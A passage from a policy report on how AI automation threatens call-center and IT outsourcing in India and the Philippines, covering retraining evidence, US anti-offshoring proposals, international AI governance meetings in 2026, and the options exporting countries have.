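In India, employers helped write the government's plan. The expert council behind NITI Aayog's February 2026 roadmap had nine members, none representing workers: four heads of technology firms, two NITI Aayog officials, and one person each from McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and the trade association Nasscom. Nasscom had already shown its influence in July 2024, when the cabinet of Karnataka, the state that includes Bengaluru, approved a bill to reserve most private-sector jobs for local people. Nasscom protested, and the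 state shelved the bill within days.

### India's revenue target

The roadmap's target is $750 billion to $850 billion in annual revenue by 2035, up from about $265 billion in 2024. That would keep the industry at 7 to 8 percent of a fast-growing economy. Reaching the target requires growth of 10 to 11 percent a year, while the large Indian firms are growing at 3 to 5 percent.

| Billions of US dollars | Amount |
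|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 | 265 |
| Growth in existing services | 150–180 |
| Growth from new lines of business | 100–120 |
| Expected revenue in 2035 | 500–580 |
| Shortfall | 250–300 |
| Target for 2035 | 750–850 |

The largest new line of business is AI agents, worth $40 billion to $50 billion, including software that does work clients now give to their own staff. Research services, software products and data centers make up most of the rest. The expected revenue already includes all of these and still falls short. NITI Aayog names no other business that would fill the gap, which is about as large as the whole industry was in 2024.

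The target is for revenue, so India could meet it without adding many jobs. NITI Aayog gives a figure of 7.5 million to 8 million technology professionals, which appears to be a projection, and thinks retraining and redeployment could save about 1.5 million jobs. If 8 million people worked in the industry in 2035, the target would require about $100,000 of revenue per worker, nearly twice the FY26 figure.

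NITI Aayog proposes an India AI Talent Mission for workers. A national platform would offer short certificates and "bridge" courses to help people move from declining jobs to growing ones, and the government would tie funding to employment results. Nasscom would help identify which jobs are disappearing. NITI Aayog concedes that today's courses have "limited linkage to hiring or redeployment outcomes", but it doesn't estimate what the new ones would cost. It also asks firms to spend 1 to 2 percent of revenue on research, which would be $3 billion to $6 billion a year at the industry's current size.

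The plan also responds to American protectionism. Because almost 60 percent of the industry's exports go to the United States, NITI Aayog recommends trade missions to Japan, the Middle East and Germany for smaller firms that buyers there don't know. In *Make India the HQ of global infotech calls*, Nambiar (2026) argues that Indians worry too much about American visas. He considers the weakening link between revenue and headcount a bigger change, and thinks India should respond by designing more of its own products.

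### Competing for in-house centers

India and the Philippines both want more in-house offshore centers. NITI Aayog proposes a single online application for the central, state and municipal approvals that now take investors months. Karnataka's 2024 policy aims for 500 new centers and 350,000 jobs by 2029. The Philippines has about 200 centers, and IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, expects growth to come from banking, financial services and health care. Nearshore Americas reports that the Philippine centers have created more than 20,000 jobs "so far". That figure must cover only recent additions, since IBPAP counts 270,000 workers in the centers.

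These centers pay better and do harder work than the average call center, but they give the host country little control over the gains from automation. Because a parent company usually pays its center's costs plus a markup, it gets the whole saving when software replaces staff. The number of jobs in these centers therefore falls unless the parent orders at least as much extra work as the software saves.

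Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub's coding assistant also examined multinationals. These firms' technical hiring fell after they adopted the tool, and it did not shift toward India. The jobs a government gains by attracting such companies are more at risk from AI than from rival outsourcers.

### Upskill into what?

IBPAP's outgoing president says the group's strategy has moved from adding workers to building skills in AI and more valuable services (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026). The 2028 targets imply a modest change, with revenue per worker rising from about $21,300 in 2025 ($40.3 billion divided by 1.89 million workers) to $23,600 in the best case. That is about 3.4 percent a year, which ordinary pay increases could account for.

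The Philippine government has paid for call-center training since at least 2006, when it put 500 million pesos into scholarships. Much of the training was for "near-hires", applicants who had just missed the hiring standard and needed a few weeks of English and practice. This suited an industry that was short of entry-level workers. If software takes over the simple calls, a few weeks of English won't be enough to prepare applicants for the calls that remain.

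University of the Philippines economist J.C. Punongbayan asks in The Straits Times what workers should "upskill into". He wants the government and IBPAP to identify the tasks employers need, the skills workers lack and the jobs trainees could realistically get. He suggests training for complex customer support, financial analysis, health care administration and the supervision of automated processes. He also wants public money to go to training that meets demand employers have shown, and the government to judge courses by placement, retention and earnings.

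AI is improving at the specialized jobs on his list too, as the medical coding firms have already found, and there may be too few of those jobs. If a third of the 1.68 million call-center and business-process workers handle simple queries, and software takes half of that work within three years, as some firms told the World Bank it might, about 280,000 people would need new jobs. That is more than the 200,000 who now work in the industry's entire health care business.

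### What evaluations of training found

Official counts suggest that about four in ten people certified through short courses in PMKVY, India's main skills program, went on to a job. This rate can't show whether the training worked, because some trainees would have found jobs anyway. To measure the effect of training, evaluations compare trainees with similar people who did not get it.

Most programs do little by that standard. *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017), a review of trials by the World Bank economist David McKenzie, found that for every 100 people offered vocational training, fewer than three got a job they would not otherwise have had. The training cost between $17,000 and $60,000 for each additional person employed. An average Philippine outsourcing job yields about 51,700 pesos ($900) a year in taxes by the earlier estimate, so the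 government would need about 19 years to recover even $17,000, not counting insurance contributions.

Programs that train people for particular employers have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues, in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), studied American programs that screened applicants, taught skills for one industry, such as information technology, and worked with firms that were hiring. Trainees earned 14 to 39 percent more in the year after training, mainly because they got better-paid jobs. That supports Punongbayan's demand for a link to real vacancies. But the programs chose applicants who were likely to succeed and trained them for growing industries.

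Evidence on people who have already lost their jobs is more relevant to a laid-off call-center agent. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman studied the American program for workers displaced by foreign trade. Some applicants got help because a more lenient official happened to handle their case, which makes the comparison with rejected applicants fairly reliable. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, but the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. The benefit could fade sooner where AI keeps changing the work.

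### Paid apprenticeships

Punongbayan also proposes that employers offer paid apprenticeships and supervised progression into harder work. Call-center agents used to learn on easy queries, and the client paid for those hours. If software answers the easy queries, someone else has to pay while a beginner learns. An outsourcer that pays for this training may lose the trained agent to a competitor.

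A trial in Uganda suggests that trainees benefit from a recognized certificate. In *Tackling Youth Unemployment* (2020), Livia Alfonsi and colleagues compared six months of training inside a firm with six months at a vocational school. The firm's trainees gained sooner, but the school's trainees did better in the long run because they could prove their skills to other employers and got more job offers. An apprenticeship that ended with a certificate might offer both the early and the lasting gains, but it would also make agents easier to poach, which strengthens the case for public funding.

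A 2024 Philippine law, the Enterprise-Based Education and Training Framework Act, merged the country's apprenticeship schemes and gives employers tax deductions for on-the-job training. The deductions are worth little to outsourcers that pay the special 5 percent tax on gross income, so a direct subsidy would probably reach more of them.

AI could also make apprenticeships cheaper. With the chat assistant in the technical support study, new agents reached a given level of performance at least six months sooner. At a wage of 20,000 pesos a month, six fewer months of learning would save up to 120,000 pesos per beginner. Agents would still have to learn on real queries, so clients would have to let them handle some that software could answer.

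### The American proposals

Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* in July 2025. A company with at least 50 call-center employees would have to give the Labor Department 120 days' notice before moving 30 percent or more of a call center's volume abroad, or pay up to $10,000 a day. The department would put the company on a public list, which would bar it from federal grants and guaranteed loans for five years. A listed company that already had a grant or guaranteed loan would owe a monthly penalty of 8.3 percent of its value, or nearly the full amount over a year. A company could get off the list by bringing the jobs back.

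These penalties would apply to new moves, so they would slow the growth of Philippine call centers more than shrink them. A company could also hire its next 500 agents in Manila without moving any existing work. Other provisions would affect existing offshore work. Agents abroad would have to give their location at the start of most calls and offer a transfer to someone in the United States, and all call-center work under federal contracts would have to be done in the United States.

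The Senate version of the *Keep Call Centers in America Act* was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2495 (119th) Bill Overview*. The House version went to four committees. Both bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they pass first.

In *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), the US Federal Communications Commission proposes to cap the share of customer service calls that the telephone, cable and satellite companies it regulates may route to foreign call centers, and asks whether 30 percent would be the right limit. Only centers in the United States could handle passwords, social security numbers or bank details. Agents abroad would have to be proficient in "American Standard English" and disclose that the call was being handled overseas. Customers could ask for a transfer to an American center,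 and would then wait no longer than people whose calls went there first.

The rules would cover only some of the Philippine industry's clients, since banks, insurers and retailers are outside the FCC's usual jurisdiction. But the FCC also asks whether its authority over telephone numbers would let it extend the rules to such companies, which could bring in most of the industry's American business.

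In September 2025 Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, introduced a third proposal, the HIRE Act. It would tax American companies 25 percent on payments to foreign firms for services that benefit American consumers, and would bar them from deducting those payments from taxable income. The revenue would pay for training and apprenticeships in the United States. This bill too lapses in January unless Congress passes it.

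### How Manila and the Indian industry responded

IBPAP filed comments with the FCC together with the American Chamber of Commerce of the Philippines and the US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in Southeast Asia. They wrote that geographic caps would "reduce flexibility, increase costs, and potentially degrade service quality", according to GMA Network. Philippine government agencies argued alongside them, according to Manila Bulletin's *Protect IT-BPM's global edge* (2026), an editorial that supports the campaign. Their central claim is that customer satisfaction depends much more on training, technology and management than on location. Nasscom made its own submission, according to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026).

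American companies may have more influence with the FCC than either country does. CTIA, the wireless industry's association, estimates that the rules would cost its members more than $6.3 billion at first and at least $1.8 billion a year after that, according to the National Law Review. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Reply Comments on Onshoring FCC*, argues that the FCC has no legal power to adopt them. INCOMPAS (2026), which represents smaller telecom companies, makes the same objection. All of them would save money if the rules failed, but the legal argument doesn't depend on their motives, and a court would probably have to settle it. In November the rules were still proposals.

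### When a rule against offshoring favors software

The proposals treat AI very differently from foreign workers.

| Proposal | Offshore agents | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Call Centers in America bill | Penalties for moving work abroad; disclosure and transfer on request | Disclosure and transfer on request; no penalty for replacing staff |
| FCC rules | Cap on calls; some tasks banned; disclosure and transfer on request | No cap; possible duties for AI voice calls from abroad |
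| HIRE Act | 25 percent tax and no deduction | No tax if the supplier is American |

The Senate bill comes closest to treating AI and offshoring alike. Customers who reached an AI agent could demand a person in the United States, as could those who reached an agent in Manila. The Labor Department would also have to report federal call-center jobs lost to AI. But a company that closed a call center in Ohio and replaced it with software would not appear on the public list of companies that move call-center work abroad.

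The FCC asks for comment on AI mainly as an alternative to its rules. It also asks whether foreign callers who use artificial or recorded voices should have to disclose where they are calling from. The FCC ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so this requirement could apply to AI agents that call Americans from abroad, but not to software that answers calls from Americans.

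Suppose a phone company's agents take 600 of every 1,000 calls in Manila and 400 in Ohio, and the cap is 30 percent. It could move 300 calls to Ohio. At the costs used earlier, $2.50 a call in Manila and $4.31 in Ohio, that would add $543 to the bill. Or it could give those 300 calls to software at 99 cents each and have Ohio staff redo a fifth of them, which would save $195. Manila loses 300 calls either way, while Ohio gains 300 in the first case and only 60 in the second. (The numbers are invented, and the second option complies only if the FCC counts calls that software answers in the total.)

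The same calculation gives the highest fee at which software is cheaper than a person, again assuming that people redo a fifth of the software's answers.

| One 12-minute query | No new rule | HIRE Act tax | Only US agents allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest person | $2.50 (Manila) | $3.66 (Manila) | $4.31 (US) |
| Software is cheaper below | $2.00 | $2.93 | $3.45 |

The tax figure assumes a 21 percent corporate tax rate and no deduction for the payment or the new tax. The tax applies only to the $2.00 that goes to the outsourcer, not to the 50 cents the client spends managing the contract, so the total is $2.00 × 1.25 ÷ 0.79 + $0.50, or $3.66. On these numbers the Filipino agent would still cost less than the American after the tax, so the software vendor would benefit most. A requirement to use American agents would do more for American workers, but only on queries that software handled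 badly or expensively. Even at the $3 per resolution that Gartner expects by 2030, software would cost less than an agent in Ohio unless people had to redo more than about 30 percent of its answers.

At Fin's current price of 99 cents per resolution, software costs less than either worker on simple queries, and companies may automate those whatever Congress does. The rules matter more for the harder calls that clients now send to Manila. They would also make improving the software more profitable. The $1.8 billion a year that CTIA expects its members to pay would buy about 1.8 billion resolutions at that price.

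American farming offers a precedent. In 1964, partly to raise American workers' pay, the United States ended the bracero program, which had brought in hundreds of thousands of Mexican farm workers each year. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared states that had relied on the program with states that had not, and found that ending it did not raise farm wages. Growers of crops such as tomatoes bought existing harvesting machines, and growers of crops without good machines produced less. A phone company that could no longer use call centers in Manila might similarly give routine calls to software and leave customers with harder problems to wait longer for a person.

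## Choices in international AI governance

India and the Philippines can only lobby against American rules, but they have their own seats in the international bodies that discuss AI and digital trade. They were unusually well placed in 2026, when India hosted a global AI summit in February and the Philippines spent the year chairing the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of 11 countries. But the year's main meetings produced few binding commitments.

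| Meeting in 2026 | Result | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February | Declaration on access to AI, skills and security | No |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) ministerial, Yaoundé, March | Ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions lapsed | No longer |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July | Summary by the co-chairs | No |
| ASEAN meetings, Manila, November | Digital trade agreement | Yes, from 2027 |

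### What India got in New Delhi

India wanted the summit to focus more on access to AI than on its dangers, and the declaration does. The final text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. They include the United States and China, as well as the Philippines, Egypt, Kenya, Colombia and Costa Rica, which all sell office work abroad, but not South Africa or Jamaica.

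The text has wide support but commits its endorsers to little. They "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources, and the text uses similar wording for most of the other initiatives. On work, they take note of voluntary principles for retraining and a playbook on workforce development. The text does not mention job losses or trade in services.

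A separate set of voluntary commitments by AI companies may be more useful to the exporting countries. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effect on jobs. The data would help with the measurement problem described earlier if companies broke them down by task and country. The companies also agreed to test their models more thoroughly in languages that developers have neglected.

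India did better on investment. Its electronics minister expects more than $200 billion for AI and related technology over two years. But the two largest pledges are spread over longer periods, with $110 billion from Reliance over seven years and $100 billion from Adani by 2035. If spent evenly, they would bring a little over $50 billion in the first two years. Much of the money will go to data centers, which employ few people once built.

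During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and AI technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralized global oversight of AI. He suggested that countries build their own capabilities on top of American technology.

### The Philippine year in ASEAN

In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said the Philippines would propose a regional legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN, based on its own draft legislation, according to The Star's *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, house speaker says* (2024). Fintech News Philippines linked the urgency of the proposal to worries about the outsourcing industry. Two years later the country still had no AI law on which to base a regional framework, and Romualdez's successor,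 Faustino Dy, was urging ASEAN's parliaments to pursue their own legislation, as Lalu (2026) reported.

The Philippines' main AI proposal as ASEAN chair was for small businesses. In a joint statement after their May summit, ASEAN leaders welcomed a Philippine plan for an "AI MSME Hub" that would give small firms tools, training, advice and shared computing power (ASEAN, 2026). They also welcomed the bloc's first shared supercomputer, which runs at 4.2 petaflops. If that speed was measured in the high-precision arithmetic usually used to rank supercomputers, it equals about 120 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Leading AI companies train their models on clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

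The year's main achievement was the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which ministers signed in Manila on November 14. *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption* (Silvestre, 2026) describes it as legally binding and says it could help Filipino freelancers sell across the region. It covers online trade, data flows, payments and cybersecurity. *ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* (2026), from the British industry association techUK, adds that it bans import duties on digital transmissions and probably limits rules that force companies to store data locally. Members can still make some exceptions.

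Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected start. Ranosa-Joshi's *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (2026) puts it at 180 days after signing, which would be mid-May.

The agreement won't do much for call centers. The Asia-Pacific region buys only about $6 billion a year of the Philippine industry's services, and much of that probably comes from Australia and Japan, which are outside ASEAN. On AI, ASEAN planned for cooperation rather than rules. *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (2026), published by Vietnam's chamber of commerce (VCCI), notes that the bloc's two existing AI guides depend on each member to adopt and enforce them.

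### At the UN and the WTO

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts in 2025 to assess AI's opportunities and risks. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa serves as an independent expert and doesn't represent the Philippine government.

In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Parvathaneni (2026), India's ambassador to the UN, told the panel in June to keep strictly to its mandate, give AI's benefits equal attention and avoid "policy prescription". He also endorsed the statement of the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that includes the Philippines. India's position disadvantages its own workers, because a panel that can't recommend policies can measure how AI affects exporters of office work but can't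 propose that anyone compensate them.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue, a meeting of governments, in July. India's minister Kirti Vardhan Singh spoke there in favor of human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shaping an AI future that is safe* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists unequal access to AI, weak infrastructure and the protection of children among the recurring themes.

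Governments had more at stake at the WTO. Its members had agreed since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but they never settled whether this covered only the signal or also the software and films it carries. In Yaoundé they failed to extend the agreement. Accounts differ on why. *WTO MC14* (Down To Earth, 2026) describes a standoff between the United States, which wanted a long extension, and Brazil, which would accept only about two years. *WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference Ends in Deadlock* (The Wire) reports that India and other developing countries also opposed a long or permanent extension. According to *MC14* (Kouam, 2026), 66 countries have since agreed to keep these duties at zero among themselves.

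India has long argued that the World Trade Organization's ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions costs poorer countries revenue as more goods become digital. But India is also one of the world's largest exporters of services delivered online, so it has more to lose than most if other countries start charging duties.

### The rules at home

India has no general AI law. Its 2025 AI governance guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and propose new bodies to coordinate regulators and study safety. India's 2023 data protection law, whose main duties take effect in 2027, matters more to outsourcers. It exempts them from most duties when they process foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign client, but they must still keep the data secure.

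The Philippines has no general AI law either, and VCCI describes the country's efforts as scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates. In 2024 the privacy commission issued guidance on how the Data Privacy Act of 2012 applies to AI systems. The act exempts personal data lawfully collected abroad and processed in the Philippines. Both countries therefore leave much of the protection of foreign customers to those customers' governments and clients' contracts.

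The two countries have five options and can pursue more than one. The options differ in who would have to agree to them and in what they would do for workers.

### Keep markets and data flows open

The industry's trade associations want this most, and American companies with offices in Asia support them. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written with ASEAN's business advisers in the Philippines, also presented private-sector proposals on AI to the Philippine chairmanship in April.

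Exporters need clients to be allowed to send customers' records abroad, and they need foreign governments not to reserve the work for their own citizens. Tariffs matter less, because countries don't charge customs duties on phone calls. The EU offers a precedent for allowing data transfers. It lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy laws it judges adequate, and it recognized Japan in 2019 after Japan added stricter rules for European data. India asked the EU for similar status in trade talks more than a decade ago and didn't get it. To qualify, India and the Philippines would probably first have to remove the exemptions for foreign data from their laws, which would raise outsourcers' costs.

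A small country can also win a trade case and gain little from it. Antigua and Barbuda, which hosted online casinos, complained to the WTO in 2003 that the United States had blocked the casinos' services. It won in 2005, and arbitrators later let it retaliate with trade measures worth up to $21 million a year, but the American market stayed closed. The success of a case against the FCC's proposed cap on offshore calls would depend on whether American WTO commitments cover customer service. Such a case would also be harder to finish now because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019.

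Open data rules also help the software vendors that compete with offshore workers. But an American bank can run a chatbot in an American data center without any trade agreement. The Philippines and India would therefore not slow automation by restricting data flows, and they would lose clients who still want people. The more serious objection to open data rules is that the access they give offshore workers may lose its value as software takes over the simplest calls. The two governments therefore have reason to secure access first for claims, fraud and other regulated work, where clients are likely to need people for longer.

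### Sell human oversight and testing

Offshore workers could check AI's work instead of competing with it. The idea has scattered support. The economist J.C. Punongbayan wants Filipinos trained to supervise automated processes, and India's minister listed human oversight among his principles in Geneva. Some governments also require oversight by law. The EU's AI Act requires companies that use "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to assign people with the training and authority to oversee them. The European Commission has proposed delaying these requirements.

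The EU law creates less demand for oversight and testing work than it appears to. It usually requires a customer service chatbot only to identify itself as AI, so most of the conversations that chatbots take over from Manila's call centers create no oversight job. Developers can also certify most high-risk systems themselves. Where the law does require an outside assessor, one from outside the EU can take part only if its country has an agreement with the EU. Exporters could still sell testing work to European assessors and developers without an agreement, including tests in Indian and Philippine languages, which AI companies promised more of in New Delhi.

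An AI oversight industry that needed official recognition abroad would require courses, examinations and inspections like those for Filipino seafarers, and the foreign regulator would set the standard. Countries accept each other's maritime certificates under an international convention, which allowed about 50,000 Filipino officers to work on European-flagged ships. EU inspectors began finding faults in Philippine maritime training in 2006. The Philippine government spent years fixing them under the threat of losing recognition, and the European Commission decided only in 2023 to keep accepting the certificates.

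Checking AI output may not provide lasting work for exporting countries, since the need for it in medical coding shrank within months. But where a law requires a person to review every decision, demand for reviewers doesn't fall as the software improves. Some of these laws require a local license, as California's does for clinicians, and Americans who distrust offshore call-center agents may not want offshore reviewers either. Exporting countries therefore have an interest in strict oversight rules abroad that recognize foreign qualifications. India's support for voluntary measures in the New Delhi declaration works against that interest, because companies buy less oversight when no law requires it.

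The Philippines could gain more from this position than India. About 1.7 million people there have experience with foreign customers, and many of them would otherwise have worse jobs. India could do the more technical testing, which pays better but employs fewer people.

### Ask for transition finance or a share of the profits

In Geneva, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization whose members include India and the Philippines, asked for a framework that shares AI's benefits and warned that developing countries could become dependent on foreign systems trained on their own data (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed a $3 billion fund for skills, data and computing power in developing countries, and in November he urged ASEAN leaders to widen access to AI's benefits (Silvestre,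 *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*, 2026).

A fund financed by a levy on AI companies would be small compared with the losses, even if rich countries handed over everything they collected. In the earlier stress test, a 20 percent fall in outsourcing revenue cost the Philippines alone $5.6 billion a year, and the levy would have to be high to replace that. If a vendor earns 99 cents for a query that used to bring the Philippines $2, a 5 percent levy collects about 5 cents, or a fortieth of the lost revenue.

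Countries can tax AI services sold to their own residents without other countries' permission. Since June 2025 the Philippines has charged its 12 percent value-added tax on digital services from foreign companies. The tax doesn't apply when an American insurer replaces Filipino agents with American software, because the software is sold entirely within the United States.

Governments are negotiating a UN tax convention with a protocol on cross-border services, which could give more taxing rights to the country where the customer is. That is attractive to most developing countries, which buy more digital services than they sell. It could hurt India and the Philippines, because a rule that let the Philippines tax an American AI company would also let the United States tax a Philippine call center. A 5 percent tax on recorded receipts would cost the Philippine industry $1.7 billion a year and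 India's about $10 billion. India has already tried a milder version, a levy on foreign digital companies that it introduced in 2016 and had abolished by 2025, while under pressure from the United States.

Loans are a more realistic request. In 2004, a year before rich countries ended the quotas that had guaranteed poorer ones a share of the clothing trade, the International Monetary Fund made it easier to borrow to cover expected export losses. Bangladesh, the Dominican Republic and Madagascar used the arrangement. The Fund's members could do the same for lost service exports under its existing powers, without the consent of any AI company. The United States has the largest vote in the Fund, but it would be approving loans that countries repay.

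Nobody knows how much of a loss AI caused. The revenue of TP, a call-center company, fell for several reasons at once. A lender can avoid having to settle the cause by lending against the fall in export receipts, as the IMF does for other shocks. The feared loss may never come, as when Bangladesh's clothing exports grew after the quotas ended, but a loan arrangement costs little in that case. Loans suit temporary gaps, though, and a country that has lost its call centers for good has to repay them from other income.

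### Build models or use open ones

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the New Delhi summit that every organization using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". He sells an alternative to American models, so he has an interest in the argument, but a US government action four months later supported it. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both cases.

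It is unclear whether outsourcers abroad lost any work in those 19 days. Infosys's AI revenue rose sharply in the following quarter, so any damage there didn't last, though quarterly accounts are too coarse to show a loss of a few weeks. Most customer service doesn't need the most advanced model, and Anthropic's older models and competitors' models remained available. Software firms that had built coding tools around the withdrawn models had more to lose.

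A longer or narrower order would be a bigger threat. If Washington barred access to a model from abroad but allowed it at home, a bank in New York could keep using the tool while its contractors in Chennai couldn't, giving the bank a new reason to move the work back. Such an order would be harder to fight than the bills against offshoring because the government could justify it on security grounds.

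Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a partial substitute. No government can recall a copy that is already on an Indian server. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. That puts Ergo roughly where closed models were in early June, just before the order. Since companies were already automating calls with those models, a gap of this size would matter little for an outsourcer's routine queries and more for difficult programming.

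Exporters may be unable to use the Chinese models for their best customers. American banks, insurers and government contractors may refuse to let these models handle customer data, and both India and the Philippines have joined an alliance that Nolan describes as an effort to counter Chinese AI. For American clients' work, the practical gap is therefore closer to six months than three. Running an open model also requires chips, and Washington controls their export too.

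India is trying to build its own AI models. Its government rents out about 38,000 chips at subsidized prices, and Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that used them, has presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. These models are mainly valuable for Indian languages and government services, and an American client choosing software for its American customers has little reason to prefer them. The Philippines can adapt existing models more cheaply, as Singapore has done with SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages that it builds largely on other companies' open weights.

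A domestic model can replace a call-center agent as easily as a foreign one can, but it does change where the money goes. Levy Yeyati's result depends on the model supplier's share of the saving from automation, and competition from open models holds that share down whether or not the country built them. Outsourcers can get most of that benefit by writing contracts and software that let them switch models, at a small fraction of the cost of training one. Often, however, the client chooses the model, and then these preparations matter only if the client allows the switch.

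### Act through a bloc

ASEAN is the obvious bloc for the Philippines to work through on AI governance. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said in October that ASEAN's digital agreement would guide the region on AI, according to CNA's *Landmark ASEAN digital pact will guide region on AI, digital economy* (2026). CSIS, a think tank, values the agreement for combining separate initiatives on payments, data and consumer protection into one binding text. Negotiations took about three years. The members also agreed to ban digital duties, just after the WTO, which has more than 160 members, had lost its own ban.

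Industry groups can act faster than governments. In November, ASEAN's banking associations agreed to work toward common minimum standards for governing AI in banks (Magsaysay, 2026, *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework*). If the standards recognized reviewers trained in any member country, Philippine outsourcers could sell the same oversight service to banks in several countries.

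ASEAN works by consensus, though, and most of its members buy office services or want to start selling them, so they have little reason to use their influence to help Philippine call centers. RSIS (2025), a Singapore institute, expected the success of the Philippine agenda to depend on how regional and local incentives combined. The outcome fits that view, since the chairmanship's AI plans were mostly about small businesses, which exist in all 11 countries.

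A group of the exporters themselves would match their interests better, and the Cairns Group is a possible model. In 1986, 14 farm exporters, including the Philippines and Colombia, began negotiating together even though they competed for the same buyers, and they helped bring agriculture under global trade rules. Costa Rica and South Africa joined later. A similar group for office work could argue jointly against caps on offshore calls or ask the IMF for a lending arrangement. In the American proceeding, IBPAP and Nasscom made separate submissions.

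A group of countries that export call-center, back-office and IT work couldn't keep prices up, because clients would automate sooner if its members agreed to charge more. The group would also have to include India, which needs it least.

### Who has leverage

India has bargaining power with AI companies. Anthropic calls India its second-largest market, according to Nolan, and OpenAI will be the first customer of a data center business run by TCS. Multinationals also hire Indian engineers for their in-house centers. India can ask for local investment, cheaper access to AI, testing in its languages and engineering jobs, and it has obtained some of each.

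That influence does little to protect exports, because the decisions to automate are made in the clients' countries. If India banned a foreign chatbot at home, an insurer in Connecticut could still use it in place of agents in Chennai. India's dependence on American clients also limits how hard it can press Washington. At the WTO, India can block what other members want and has been willing to do so. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, reports that India was the last member opposed to adding an investment agreement with 129 participants to the WTO's rules. India could trade a veto for protection of its service exports, but only if it is prepared to give way on something.

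The Philippines' leverage comes from its geography and its alliance with the United States. It joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative in April, and the two governments announced a 4,000-acre industrial zone on Luzon, according to The Star's *The Philippines joins led US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right* argues that the country has an accidental advantage, since its neighbors are much more entangled with Chinese money and technology and the Philippines can present itself as an allied supplier. But the article notes that the Pax Silica declaration is two pages long and unenforceable.

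Philippine Finance Secretary Frederick Go wants the country to play a larger role in the global AI race, according to *Go pushes bigger Philippine role in global AI, chip race* (Magsaysay, 2026). The factories that Pax Silica might bring would employ different people from those who now work in call centers. A more useful bargain for call-center workers would have Manila offer land and supply agreements if the United States exempts allied countries from its limits on offshore calls. The United States might be unable to deliver this even if it agreed, because the diplomats who negotiate Pax Silica don't control the FCC or Congress.

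Jamaica, Kenya and other small exporters lack India's market and the Philippines' military importance, so other governments have little reason to offer them special deals. They gain most from general rules, such as open data flows or IMF lending on fixed terms. They can also move faster to have their privacy protections recognized by the EU. A country with a few tens of thousands of outsourcing workers could apply European privacy rules to all its outsourcers, but the cost would be hard to impose on an industry of six million workers.

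The exporting countries' interests conflict in several places. An exemption for allies would help the Philippines partly by shifting calls there from countries without one, and India might seek its own. The smaller exporters want digital duties banned, while India wants to keep the option of charging them. The sharpest conflict is over AI, because NITI Aayog's plan for India depends on selling AI agents, some of which would answer the calls that people in Cebu, Kingston and Nairobi answer now.
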